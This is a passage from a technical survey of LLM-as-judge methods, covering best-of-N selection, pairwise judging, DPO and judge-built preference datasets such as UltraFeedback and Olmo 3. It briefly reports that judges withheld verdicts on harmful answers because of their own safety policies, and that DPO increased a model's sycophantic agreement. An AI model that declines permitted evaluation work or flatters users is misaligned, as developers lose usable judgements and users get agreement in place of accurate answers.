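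A best-of-N system usually draws all its candidates from one policy, whereas the main benchmark mixes several. Landesberg ran a pilot of the single-policy setup, with four samples from Llama-3.3-70B per prompt, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 as the reference evaluator. The overall correlation was 0.70 and the within-prompt correlation 0.29, but recovery was only 2.2%, with a top-1 accuracy of 27.4%. The pilot had only 24 prompts, far too few for a reliable estimate, but it is the closest match to ordinary use and gave the worst of these results.

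The source of the reference labels in the main benchmark is uncertain. Landesberg took them as given from an earlier evaluation project and doesn't say who or what produced them. One remark in the appendix implies that they came from humans. But the data closely resemble those in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), an earlier paper from the same project, which used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The reference evaluator in that paper was GPT-5, the same version that Landesberg later used as the judge.

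The labels are therefore probably GPT-5 scores. If so, the 21.0% measures how well one set of GPT-5 scores predicts another and is weak evidence about human preferences. GPT-5.2's lead in the table might also be partly due to its similarity to the model that produced the labels. The size of every recovery figure depends on the source of the labels, though the distinction between overall and within-prompt agreement does not.

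### Does pairwise judging recover more?

If coarse scores hide differences that the judge can detect, direct comparisons should raise recovery. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, using GPT-5 both to score each answer and to compare the two directly. Comparison cut ties from 59.8% of the pairs to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures are somewhat high because one answer was deliberately unhelpful in 500 of the pairs. The test also covered only best-of-2 selection.

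Two further tests used four candidates per prompt. In the first, Landesberg ranked the candidates for 3,741 prompts using the available pairwise verdicts, and recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3%. But only 0.02% of the prompts had verdicts on all six pairs. The second test, a stricter audit, ran all six comparisons for each prompt and counted the tokens used.

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, pointwise | Recovery, all six pairs | Tokens used by pairwise relative to pointwise |
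|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 2.1 times |

The gain disappeared, and pairwise judging did worse than pointwise scoring with both judges while using more than twice as many tokens. When pairwise judging was limited to four comparisons per prompt, so that it used about as many tokens as pointwise scoring, the results were 14.5% and 73.2%, still below the pointwise results. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparisons depends on the judge and the task.

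The audit covers only 40 prompts, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery on them was 79.8%, compared with 21.0% on the main 5,000. An unusual sample or a change in the set-up might explain this gap, but it is much larger than the gap between pairwise and pointwise judging. The evidence supports a gain from comparisons when there are two candidates, but doesn't establish one for best-of-4.

### Finding one good answer among several

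A high score on pairs can also mislead for a purely arithmetical reason. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses real users' prompts to test evaluators both on pairs and on best-of-N selection. In the best-of-N part, each prompt comes with one winning answer and two to five losers. The evaluator passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser, so the test measures top-1 accuracy on a prepared list.

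Scores were about 17.5 points lower on average than on pairs, and the drop was larger for generative judges than for scalar models. The table gives helpfulness results for four of the generative judges.

| Judge | Pairs | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.3% | 28.9% |

Repeated comparisons alone would produce much of the fall in accuracy. If each of GPT-4o's comparisons were right 81.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would rank the winner above two losers on 66% of prompts and above five on 36%. A judge with a respectable score on pairs can therefore often choose the wrong answer from a larger set, even if its individual comparisons are no less accurate when there are more answers.

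Some judges' scores fell further on harmlessness, where Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 66.1% on pairs to 29.9% on best-of-N. Zhou and colleagues note that generative models sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful answers because of their own safety policies. A judge that won't choose between two harmful answers is of little use for filtering them.

GPT-4 Turbo labelled the answers in *RMB* by scoring each one on a five-point scale. Human annotators agreed with its preferences on about 75% of the helpfulness pairs they checked and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. To test whether the benchmark predicts how well a model selects answers, Zhou and colleagues had scalar models choose from five answers to questions in other benchmarks. *RMB*'s best-of-N scores generally predicted the results better than its pairwise scores did. The researchers didn't run this check on generative judges, which lost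 the most points on the harder best-of-N test, so it's unconfirmed whether that test is also the better predictor for them.

Longer outputs are even harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge notices one specific flaw in the work of a research agent, which searches for information over many steps and then writes a report. Earlier benchmarks, including the JETTS reranking benchmark of 2025, usually test judges on complete answers. For REFLECT, a language model introduces a known error by editing a single step of an agent's work or a single passage of its report. Two trained annotators then check that the error is in the edited version and not in the original.

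The judge scores both versions and succeeds only if it gives the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B had the best success rate for flaws in reasoning, at 45.7%, and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best rates for flaws in tool use (54.5%) and in the report (47.5%). The other models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. A success rate below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because ties count as failures. When scores are tied, though, a filter has to choose at random.

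Accuracy fell again in the best-of-N version, where the judge has to pick the original over four to seven flawed copies. It fell most when the judge compared the agents' full working instead of their reports. The working is longer and harder to compare, and the evidence of an error can be spread over several steps.

Judges were considerably more accurate when they scored individual steps or passages instead of the whole output. With a scoring rubric, GPT-5.4's accuracy on flaws in reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. This suggests that the judges could recognise many of the errors but missed them among the surrounding text. But some problems, such as a report that drifts from its topic, were easier to detect in the whole output.

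These accuracies can't be converted into the share of the possible gain that judge selection captures. Each flawed copy differs from the original in one place, and the user may lose little if the judge picks a copy with a slightly weaker passage. REFLECT shows that judges often miss a planted flaw, but we would need a separate measure of quality to know how much that matters.

### Answers that were never sampled

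Recovery compares the judge's choice with the best candidate in the sample. If every candidate is unacceptable, a judge with 100% recovery still returns an unacceptable answer of the kind Rho and Lee counted.

The chance of having something worth selecting is called coverage. If the policy writes a correct answer with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct is

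$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.01$, four samples contain a correct answer 4% of the time, 16 samples 15% of the time, and 300 samples 95% of the time. The probability of returning a correct answer is the coverage multiplied by the probability that the judge selects a correct answer when there is one. With $p = 0.05$ and 16 samples, coverage is 56%. A judge that selects a correct answer in 70% of those cases returns one on 39% of prompts, while a perfect judge would return one on 56%.

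The same calculation applies to bad answers. In a proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), one particular answer has a probability of at least $3/N$ per sample, so it appears among the N samples with probability greater than $1-e^{-3}$, or about 95%. The case is built so that selection does badly whenever this answer is present. Best-of-N then falls short of the best achievable policy by at least

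$$\big(1-e^{-3}\big)\sqrt{\frac{N\varepsilon^2}{32}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. Quadrupling N doubles this minimum shortfall. With an error of 0.1, for example, it is about 0.095 at N = 32 and 0.19 at N = 128. This is a worst case, constructed for the proof, and most prompts will be kinder. But it rules out any general promise that more samples bring the result closer to the best possible answer when the reward model is imperfect.

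### More samples or more judging?

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on more candidates or on more readings of each one. The normal model gives a way to compare them. Suppose that a single reading has correlation $r$ with quality, and that two readings of the same answers have correlation $\rho$ with each other. Averaging K readings raises the correlation with quality to

$$r_K = r\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}}.$$

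If the errors in the readings were unrelated, $\rho$ would be low and averaging would help a great deal. Shared errors limit the gain, so $r_K$ can't exceed $r/\sqrt{\rho}$ however many readings the judge makes.

For example, let $r = 0.27$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and suppose that one reading takes as much compute as one sample, which is plausible for a judge that writes out its reasoning. Each candidate then takes 2 units of compute with one reading and 3 with two.

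| Budget, in units | One reading per candidate | Two readings per candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 candidates, gain 0.34 | 4 candidates, gain 0.32 |
| 96 | 48 candidates, gain 0.60 | 32 candidates, gain 0.65 |

On the small budget, extra samples help more than a second reading because the first few candidates add the most. On the large budget, another candidate adds little, so a second reading helps more. The balance also depends on how much compute a reading takes. If it takes only a tenth as much as a sample, a budget of 12 covers ten candidates with either one or two readings each, and two readings give 0.48, compared with 0.42 for one. On problems that the policy rarely solves, extra samples become more useful again, since further readings can't help unless one of the candidates is correct.

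Landesberg tested repeated scoring on 500 prompts with four candidates each. Averaging five scores per candidate instead of using one cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, and each prompt needed 20 judge calls instead of four. A simulated version that rescored only the top two candidates, and only when the leader was ahead by less than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls.

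Asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35% on 300 prompts and increased its output from 6 tokens to 287. The prompts were open-ended, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from reasoning on mathematics problems.

The developer can also vary the number of samples by prompt. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule for when to stop sampling. The program scores each answer as it arrives and, after three answers, estimates the average and spread of the scores. It then draws another sample only if the expected improvement in the best score exceeds a fixed penalty for sampling again. It stops early if the scores vary little or one answer is already far above the average.

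Wan and colleagues compared this rule with best-of-32 on competition mathematics and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers. A scalar reward model scored the answers in both cases. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B as the policy.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: average samples | AlpacaEval: win rate | AlpacaEval: average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.0% | 1 | 22.5% | 1 |
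| BEACON | 54.0% | 6.5 | 33.5% | 7.8 |
| Best-of-32 | 55.2% | 32 | 36.0% | 32 |

On mathematics, drawing about a fifth of the samples gave 90% of the improvement. The saving was smaller for a weaker policy, Llama-3.2-3B, which needed an average of 15.8 samples to come within a point of its best-of-32 result. Drawing samples one at a time takes longer than drawing them together, although small batches reduce the delay.

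BEACON stops sampling when the reward model's score, rather than the answer's quality, is unlikely to rise enough. If the judge's scores correlate weakly with quality, the rule would keep sampling for higher scores that bring little improvement in the answer. In the normal model with $r = 0.27$, each standard deviation of score brings only 0.27 standard deviations of quality. The cost per sample should therefore reflect the judge's within-prompt correlation with quality.

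## How does a judge turn sampled answers into a DPO dataset?

Best-of-N selection requires extra samples and verdicts every time a user sends a prompt. A developer can instead do this work up front by collecting the judge's choices on a fixed set of prompts and training the policy on them. The trained policy then needs only one sample per prompt and no judge.

### Training on the winners

The simplest filter keeps the best answer to each prompt and throws the others away. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe it as a loop. The policy writes K answers to each prompt in a batch, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The policy then trains on these winners by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a given text:

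$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{winners}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $y_w$ is the winning answer. The loop repeats with the improved policy until the reward stops rising. According to *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), Meta's Llama 2 went through several rounds of this kind of training, called rejection sampling, before its online reinforcement learning.

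The method is easy to run. It uses only the ranking of the scores, not their scale. Sampling, scoring and training happen separately, so the computer can hold one model in memory at a time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual online method when Dong and colleagues wrote, typically holds four at once.

The drawback is that much of the judge's work goes unused. In the running example, the developer keeps B and discards A, C and D. The policy learns to write answers like B, but the loss contains no information about what made D worse. If B is close to what the policy would have written anyway, the policy learns little from it.

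### From a reward to the DPO loss

DPO trains on the loser as well as the winner. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective that developers were already using for reinforcement learning from human feedback:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The policy should get a high reward $r$ while staying close to the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of KL divergence.

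The first step is to find the best possible policy under this objective. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

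Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels out of that difference. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, the score that the policy's own probabilities assign to an answer. Putting it into the loss for a scalar reward model gives

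$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The policy replaces the reward model. Each training step calculates the probabilities of two stored answers under two models, without sampling new answers or calling the judge.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 3 nats and lowered that of the rejected answer by 7. The log-ratio margin is the difference between these two changes, which is 10. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 1, so the loss is 0.31, the same as for a reward model that scores the two answers 2 and 1. The loss would also be 0.31 if the chosen answer had fallen by 5 nats and the rejected one by 15. DPO therefore trains the model to widen the gap between the answers, but doesn't guarantee that the chosen one becomes more likely.

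In the formula for $\pi^*$, a smaller $\beta$ makes the same difference in reward change the policy more. If B's reward exceeds A's by 0.2, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.5 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Ideally, the reference policy is the model that wrote the answers, but developers often use answers from other models. When the original model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers and using the result as the reference policy. This makes the stored answers more probable under the reference policy.

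The gradient of the loss shows which pairs have the most influence. Each pair pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a weight of

$$\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big).$$

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 once the chosen answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate. However, the loss treats a mislabelled pair the same way as a pair the policy hasn't learned yet, so mislabelled pairs can keep a high weight too.

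### From prompts to a frozen dataset

Building the pairs takes six steps:

1. Choose prompts. They should resemble real requests, but the judge must also be able to assess the answers. Khaki and colleagues advise staying close to the prompts in the reward model's own training data.
2. Sample candidates. They can come from the policy itself, which exposes its own typical mistakes, or from a pool of different models, which gives more variety.
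3. Judge. The judge scores or compares the candidates, as it would for best-of-N.
4. Form pairs. A fixed rule decides which answer becomes the chosen one and which the rejected one.
5. Filter. The program drops ties, pairs with small score gaps and pairs on which the judge changes its verdict when the order changes.
6. Freeze and train. The set stays fixed while the policy trains on it.

Sampling and scoring the answers takes most of the computation. Khaki and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of about 10,300 prompts from one dataset, and scored all of the roughly 165,000 answers with a reward model. Wan and colleagues propose that their early-stopping rule, BEACON, could also reduce the computation needed to build preference data. Once the dataset is complete, developers can inspect the labels before training, then train on it as often as they like with different settings.

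### Which answers to pair

Four candidates allow six pairs, and the pairing rule determines which pairs are used to train the policy. The table applies three rules to the running example, in which the scores are 8, 8, 7 and 4 and B ranks above A in the comparisons. Each pair lists the chosen answer first.

| Rule | Pairs | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | (B, D) | Everything about A and C |
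| Best against random | (B, A), (B, C) or (B, D), with equal probability | The two answers not drawn |
| Score gap of at least 2 | (A, D), (B, D), (C, D) | The order of A, B and C |

Pairing the best answer in a pool with the worst gives the clearest contrast, but the dataset no longer records how much better one answer was than another. West-of-N, a 2024 method by Pace and colleagues, uses this rule to build training data for reward models.

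Pairing the best answer with a random one sometimes produces the same pair and sometimes produces (B, A), where the judge could easily be wrong. The gap rule uses more of the candidates, but in this example D is the rejected answer in every pair. The policy would therefore learn to avoid D's faults but learn little about what separates a good answer from a very good one.

RS-DPO, the method of Khaki and colleagues, uses a smooth version of the gap rule. It keeps every pair for which

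$$\sigma\left(\frac{r_i-r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta,$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores, $\tau$ adjusts for their scale and $\eta$ is the threshold. With $\tau = 1$, a threshold of 0.85 requires a gap of at least 1.73. Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, so one prompt can contribute many training examples, while the other two rules contribute one each.

Khaki and colleagues compared the pairing rules using a scalar reward model as the filter and GPT-4 to grade the trained policies. RS-DPO did best, followed by pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing the best answer with a random one lowered the policy's MT-bench score below its starting point. They attribute this to rejected answers that happened to be good. Lowering RS-DPO's threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 improved results, but at 0.80 they fell slightly in two cases. RS-DPO also had more pairs to train on, so its lead may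 be due as much to the number of pairs as to the pairing rule.

The number of candidates matters as well as the rule. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs if the judge never errs. Their cleanest result applies to a simplified case in which the winner comes from one batch of N answers and the loser from another. Take an answer that beats a share $u$ of everything the policy might write. If each possible answer is rare, the learned score under best against worst becomes

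$$(N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u},$$

plus a constant for the prompt. The scores rise with $u$, so they put the answers in the right order. Their spread, though, depends on N. An answer that beats 80% of the alternatives leads one that beats 50% by 4.2 when N is 4 and by 20.8 when N is 16, although neither answer has changed. DPO fits the same kind of loss, so a policy flexible enough to match these targets would move much further from the reference with the larger N.

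A larger N also makes comparisons between middling answers rare. When the best answer is paired with the worst, both fall in the middle half of the quality range only if all N candidates do. That happens for a quarter of pairs when N is 2, 6% when N is 4 and about one in 65,000 when N is 16. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce, so that each pair has a wide margin, and a smaller N when generating answers is the bottleneck. The winner's quality alone is a poor predictor of a pair's usefulness.

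### What a wrong label does

Real judges do err, and the DPO loss shows how the errors affect the policy. Suppose the judge mislabels a share $e$ of a group of similar pairs, and the policy can't tell the mislabelled ones from the rest. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the log-ratio margin in favour of the better answer. The average loss is then

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(m) = 1-e$, so the loss is lowest at

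$$m = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Error rate e | Optimal m | Log-ratio margin with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 |
| 0.20 | 1.39 | 13.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Random errors therefore shrink the margin the model learns but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more often than not. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 was right on 78.5% of the pairs it had scored as ties, which corresponds to an optimal $m$ of 1.30. With no errors, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the optimum is infinite.

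A consistent bias is worse than random error. If a judge nearly always prefers the longer answer, then on pairs where the shorter answer is better, its error rate is well above 0.5, the optimal $m$ is negative, and training makes the policy prefer the worse answer. With more pairs of the same kind, the policy learns this wrong preference more precisely. Long training is also risky because most datasets contain only one label per pair, so a large model can memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging them with the right ones.

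The pairing rule affects the error rate, because a judge is more reliable when answers are far apart. The normal model used earlier for recovery gives an idea of the size of the effect. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 between score and quality, GPT-5's figure in Landesberg's main test, the judge would mislabel about 41% of randomly drawn pairs. The approximate rates for pairs built from N candidates are lower:

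| Rule | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Best against random | 39% | 36% |
| Best against worst | 34% | 24% |

Pairing the best-scored answer with the worst-scored one still produces many wrong labels when the judge is this weak. Discarding pairs with small score gaps would lower the error rates further, but those pairs contain the fine distinctions that the policy may most need once it writes good answers.

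### UltraFeedback and Tülu 3

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early large dataset of this kind, and later open projects copied its design. The team collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models answered each instruction, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. This produced 255,864 answers. The pool included large and small models from the same family so that one family's style would appear in both good and bad answers. To add variety, the system prompt for each answer also included a random principle, such as a request to express uncertainty.

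GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each quality had its own prompt, which described what every score meant. For instruction-following, 1 meant the answer was irrelevant, 3 meant it met either the goal or the restrictions but not both, and 5 meant it met every requirement. GPT-4 read all four answers together and gave a reason for each score. Each answer's average across the four qualities determined its overall rank, and the ranks yielded 340,025 pairs. Four answers allow six pairs per instruction, so this is about 89% of the possible pairs, and ties probably account for most of the rest.

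One published example asks when to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave Falcon-40B's answer a 3, its own a 4, and those from LLaMA2-70B and UltraLM-13B a 5 each. It marked down the Falcon-40B and GPT-4 answers for lack of detail, and they were also the two shortest. If the best answer were paired with the worst on this score alone, a tie-break would have to pick the chosen answer from the two that scored 5. Either choice would make the pair favour a longer answer.

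Cui and colleagues also had GPT-4 give each answer a single overall score in a separate call. On three tests of human preference, a reward model trained on these scores was nearly as accurate as one trained on the four-part grades, but on a fourth its accuracy was 62.0% against 65.2%. The four-part grades may have done better because reading the answers together kept GPT-4's standards more consistent, or because grading separate qualities made its task clearer, but this comparison can't show which.

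The 2023 project used its pairs to train a reward model for best-of-N and online reinforcement learning. The same pairs can be used for DPO unchanged. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, included a DPO stage. Its preference mixture followed the UltraFeedback design, with GPT-4o judging answers from a varied pool of models.

### Olmo 3: a wider gap, and sometimes no judge

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an attempt to modernise that design. The developers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. The new pairs were no better for training than those from the previous generation, and sometimes worse. The team suspected that nearly all the answers were now good, so the chosen and rejected ones hardly differed.

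They solved this by making the rejected answers worse. They included answers from weaker models in every set of candidates and used the worst answer in each set as the rejected one. With these two changes, the GPT-judged pairs clearly outperformed the older data. Better judging helped only once the candidates differed enough for the judge to tell them apart.

Half of the main pairs for the Instruct model, the version for everyday chat, involve no judge. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, about one-fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. This method, called delta learning, assumes that the larger model's answer is usually better and that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the whole set contains 125,000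 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 GPT-judged pairs and 10,000 pairs from conversations with several turns. In the Olmo team's tests, combining the delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs worked better than using either alone.

For the Think model, which writes long reasoning before it answers, all 200,000 pairs came from delta learning because there were too few open models of this type to assemble a varied pool. The team's experiments also show that winning answers can be useful in a comparison even when imitating them doesn't help, so discarding the losing answers can hurt performance. Supervised fine-tuning on the 32B model's answers lowered a development model's benchmark average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with the 0.6B model's raised it to 72.9.

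Both sources of pairs had a length bias. The chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the delta-learning pairs. The developers therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data. They set no limit for reasoning data, because longer answers tend to help there. They also tuned the size of the dataset. Performance on AlpacaEval improved up to about 75,000 to 100,000 delta-learning pairs, and adding more didn't help or made it worse.

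Doing without a judge saves money but makes the error rate harder to know. In delta learning, $e$ is the share of prompts on which the small model gives the better answer, and nobody checks the individual pairs. The policy can also learn any other trait that differs between the two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that Olmo's 7-billion-parameter model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced a lower rate than training on the delta-learning pairs alone, so the judge here seems to have filtered out some of the sycophancy that the model-size rule let through.

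## How well do models trained on judge-filtered pairs perform?

Researchers can measure what a judge contributes to a preference dataset by giving several judges the same candidate answers and training a copy of the same policy on each judge's pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Beyond Length Scaling* to test Mix-GRM, a judge with 8 billion parameters.

### Five judges, one policy

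Mix-GRM checks answers to questions of taste against a range of principles, such as accuracy and clarity, but when a question has a correct answer, it first solves the problem itself before judging the answers. It learned from about 30,000 labelled comparisons, first by imitating written judgements and then by GRPO, with a reward for verdicts that matched the label.

The policy was Llama-3-8B, already fine-tuned on chat and mathematics data. The 50,000 prompts included 10,000 from UltraFeedback and 40,000 mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini wrote five answers to each prompt. Each judge compared all ten possible pairs of answers, and the answers with the most and the fewest wins formed the training pair. In the table, instruction-following is the average win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Mathematics is the average accuracy on four problem sets.

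| Judge that labelled the pairs | Judge's accuracy on five benchmarks | Policy: instruction-following | Policy: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before DPO) | – | 5.3 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 65.2 | 11.1 | 45.6 |
| RM-R1-Instruct, 7B | 70.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 |
| RubricRM-8B | 74.7 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| FARE-8B | 75.9 | 12.0 | 45.8 |
| Mix-GRM | 79.4 | 12.1 | 46.4 |

More accurate judges tended to produce slightly better policies. Judging accuracy varied by 14 points, but the resulting policies varied by only 1.6 points in instruction-following and 0.8 points in mathematics. The least accurate judge's policy beat RubricRM's on instruction-following. The results have no error margins, so Mix-GRM's lead of 0.1 over FARE means little.

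The same judges differed far more at best-of-N selection than as filters for training data. When they chose from ten answers to each MATH problem, Mix-GRM reached 43.2% and FARE 35.2%. The policies trained on their pairs scored 27.1% and 26.9% on MATH, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different answers and policies.

One likely reason is that best-of-N gives the judge's wrong choices directly to the user, while random errors in DPO labels only shrink the margin that the policy learns. Pairing the best of five answers with the worst also leaves out comparisons between answers of similar quality, where judges probably disagree most. And if GPT-4o mini solved most of the mathematics problems, a better judge had few wrong answers to reject.

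### When a model's size replaces the judge

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced the delta-learning method behind many of Olmo 3's pairs. Its experiments started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. Tülu 3's original recipe covered 271,000 prompts, with answers from models of up to about 70 billion parameters, and grading them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took both answers in each pair from small Qwen 2.5 models and labelled the larger model's answer as the better one. They then had GPT-4o relabel the best set of these pairs. The table shows averages over 11 benchmarks.

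| Pairs used for DPO | Source of the labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | GPT-4o | 63.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | Model size | 59.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | Model size | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3B and 1.5B, relabelled | GPT-4o | 62.9 |

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Reversing the labels on the rest didn't improve the policy's average score, but it raised the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 57.7 to 62.4 and lowered accuracy on MATH from 42.6% to 40.6%. The size rule also needs two models of known strength, so when every candidate comes from the same policy, the labels have to come from another source.

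Neither Qwen model was clearly better than the policy it helped to train. This matters because the training method can determine whether answers from weaker models help or hurt, as a test with GPT-4's labels shows. Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then used them to train the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone cut its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the rejected ones, raised it to 64.5.

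Geng and colleagues explain this with a simple linear classifier, the student, that learns from two weaker classifiers, the teachers. Each is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on $\alpha$, the cosine of its angle to the ideal direction. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the values for the better and worse teacher and $\alpha_0$ the value for the student. Training pushes the student along the difference between the two teachers, and this difference points towards the ideal by $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. The student improves if

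$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0,$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's own mistakes.

Suppose the cosines are 0.3 and 0.1 for the teachers and 0.6 for the student, so the teachers classify 60% and 53% of cases correctly and the student 70%. The first term is then 0.128, and the student improves unless $s$ exceeds about 0.21. With many dimensions and unrelated mistakes, $s$ is usually close to zero. But language models that learned from similar text may share mistakes, so the result explains how weak pairs can help without guaranteeing that they will.

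### Better answers, wider gaps or harder pairs?

Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o scored a sample of answers from each model on a five-point scale. The trained policies improved as the gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen answers helped until they matched the policy's own level, but the benefit faded soon after. Training made the policy worse on two datasets, which paired chosen answers from the largest model with rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell during training, and the team suspects that DPO was suppressing good behaviour.

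In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) give far more importance to the chosen answer. They started from the same Tülu model but used a scalar reward model instead of a generative judge to sort five answers to each prompt into quality tiers. The results below come from 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. Scores are AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rates, which correct for the advantage of longer answers.

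| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.7% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Second best | 33.6% |
| Second best | Worst | 30.9% |
| Second worst | Worst | 25.8% |

A weaker chosen answer hurt performance more than a stronger rejected one. The last row also has a narrower quality gap than the second, so Pan and colleagues tested the effects of chosen-answer quality and the gap separately. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen answers added only 0.8 to 1.4.

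Their theory starts from two distributions: $\pi_w$, from which the chosen answers come, and $\pi_l$, from which the rejected ones come. If the two answers in a pair are independent draws, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

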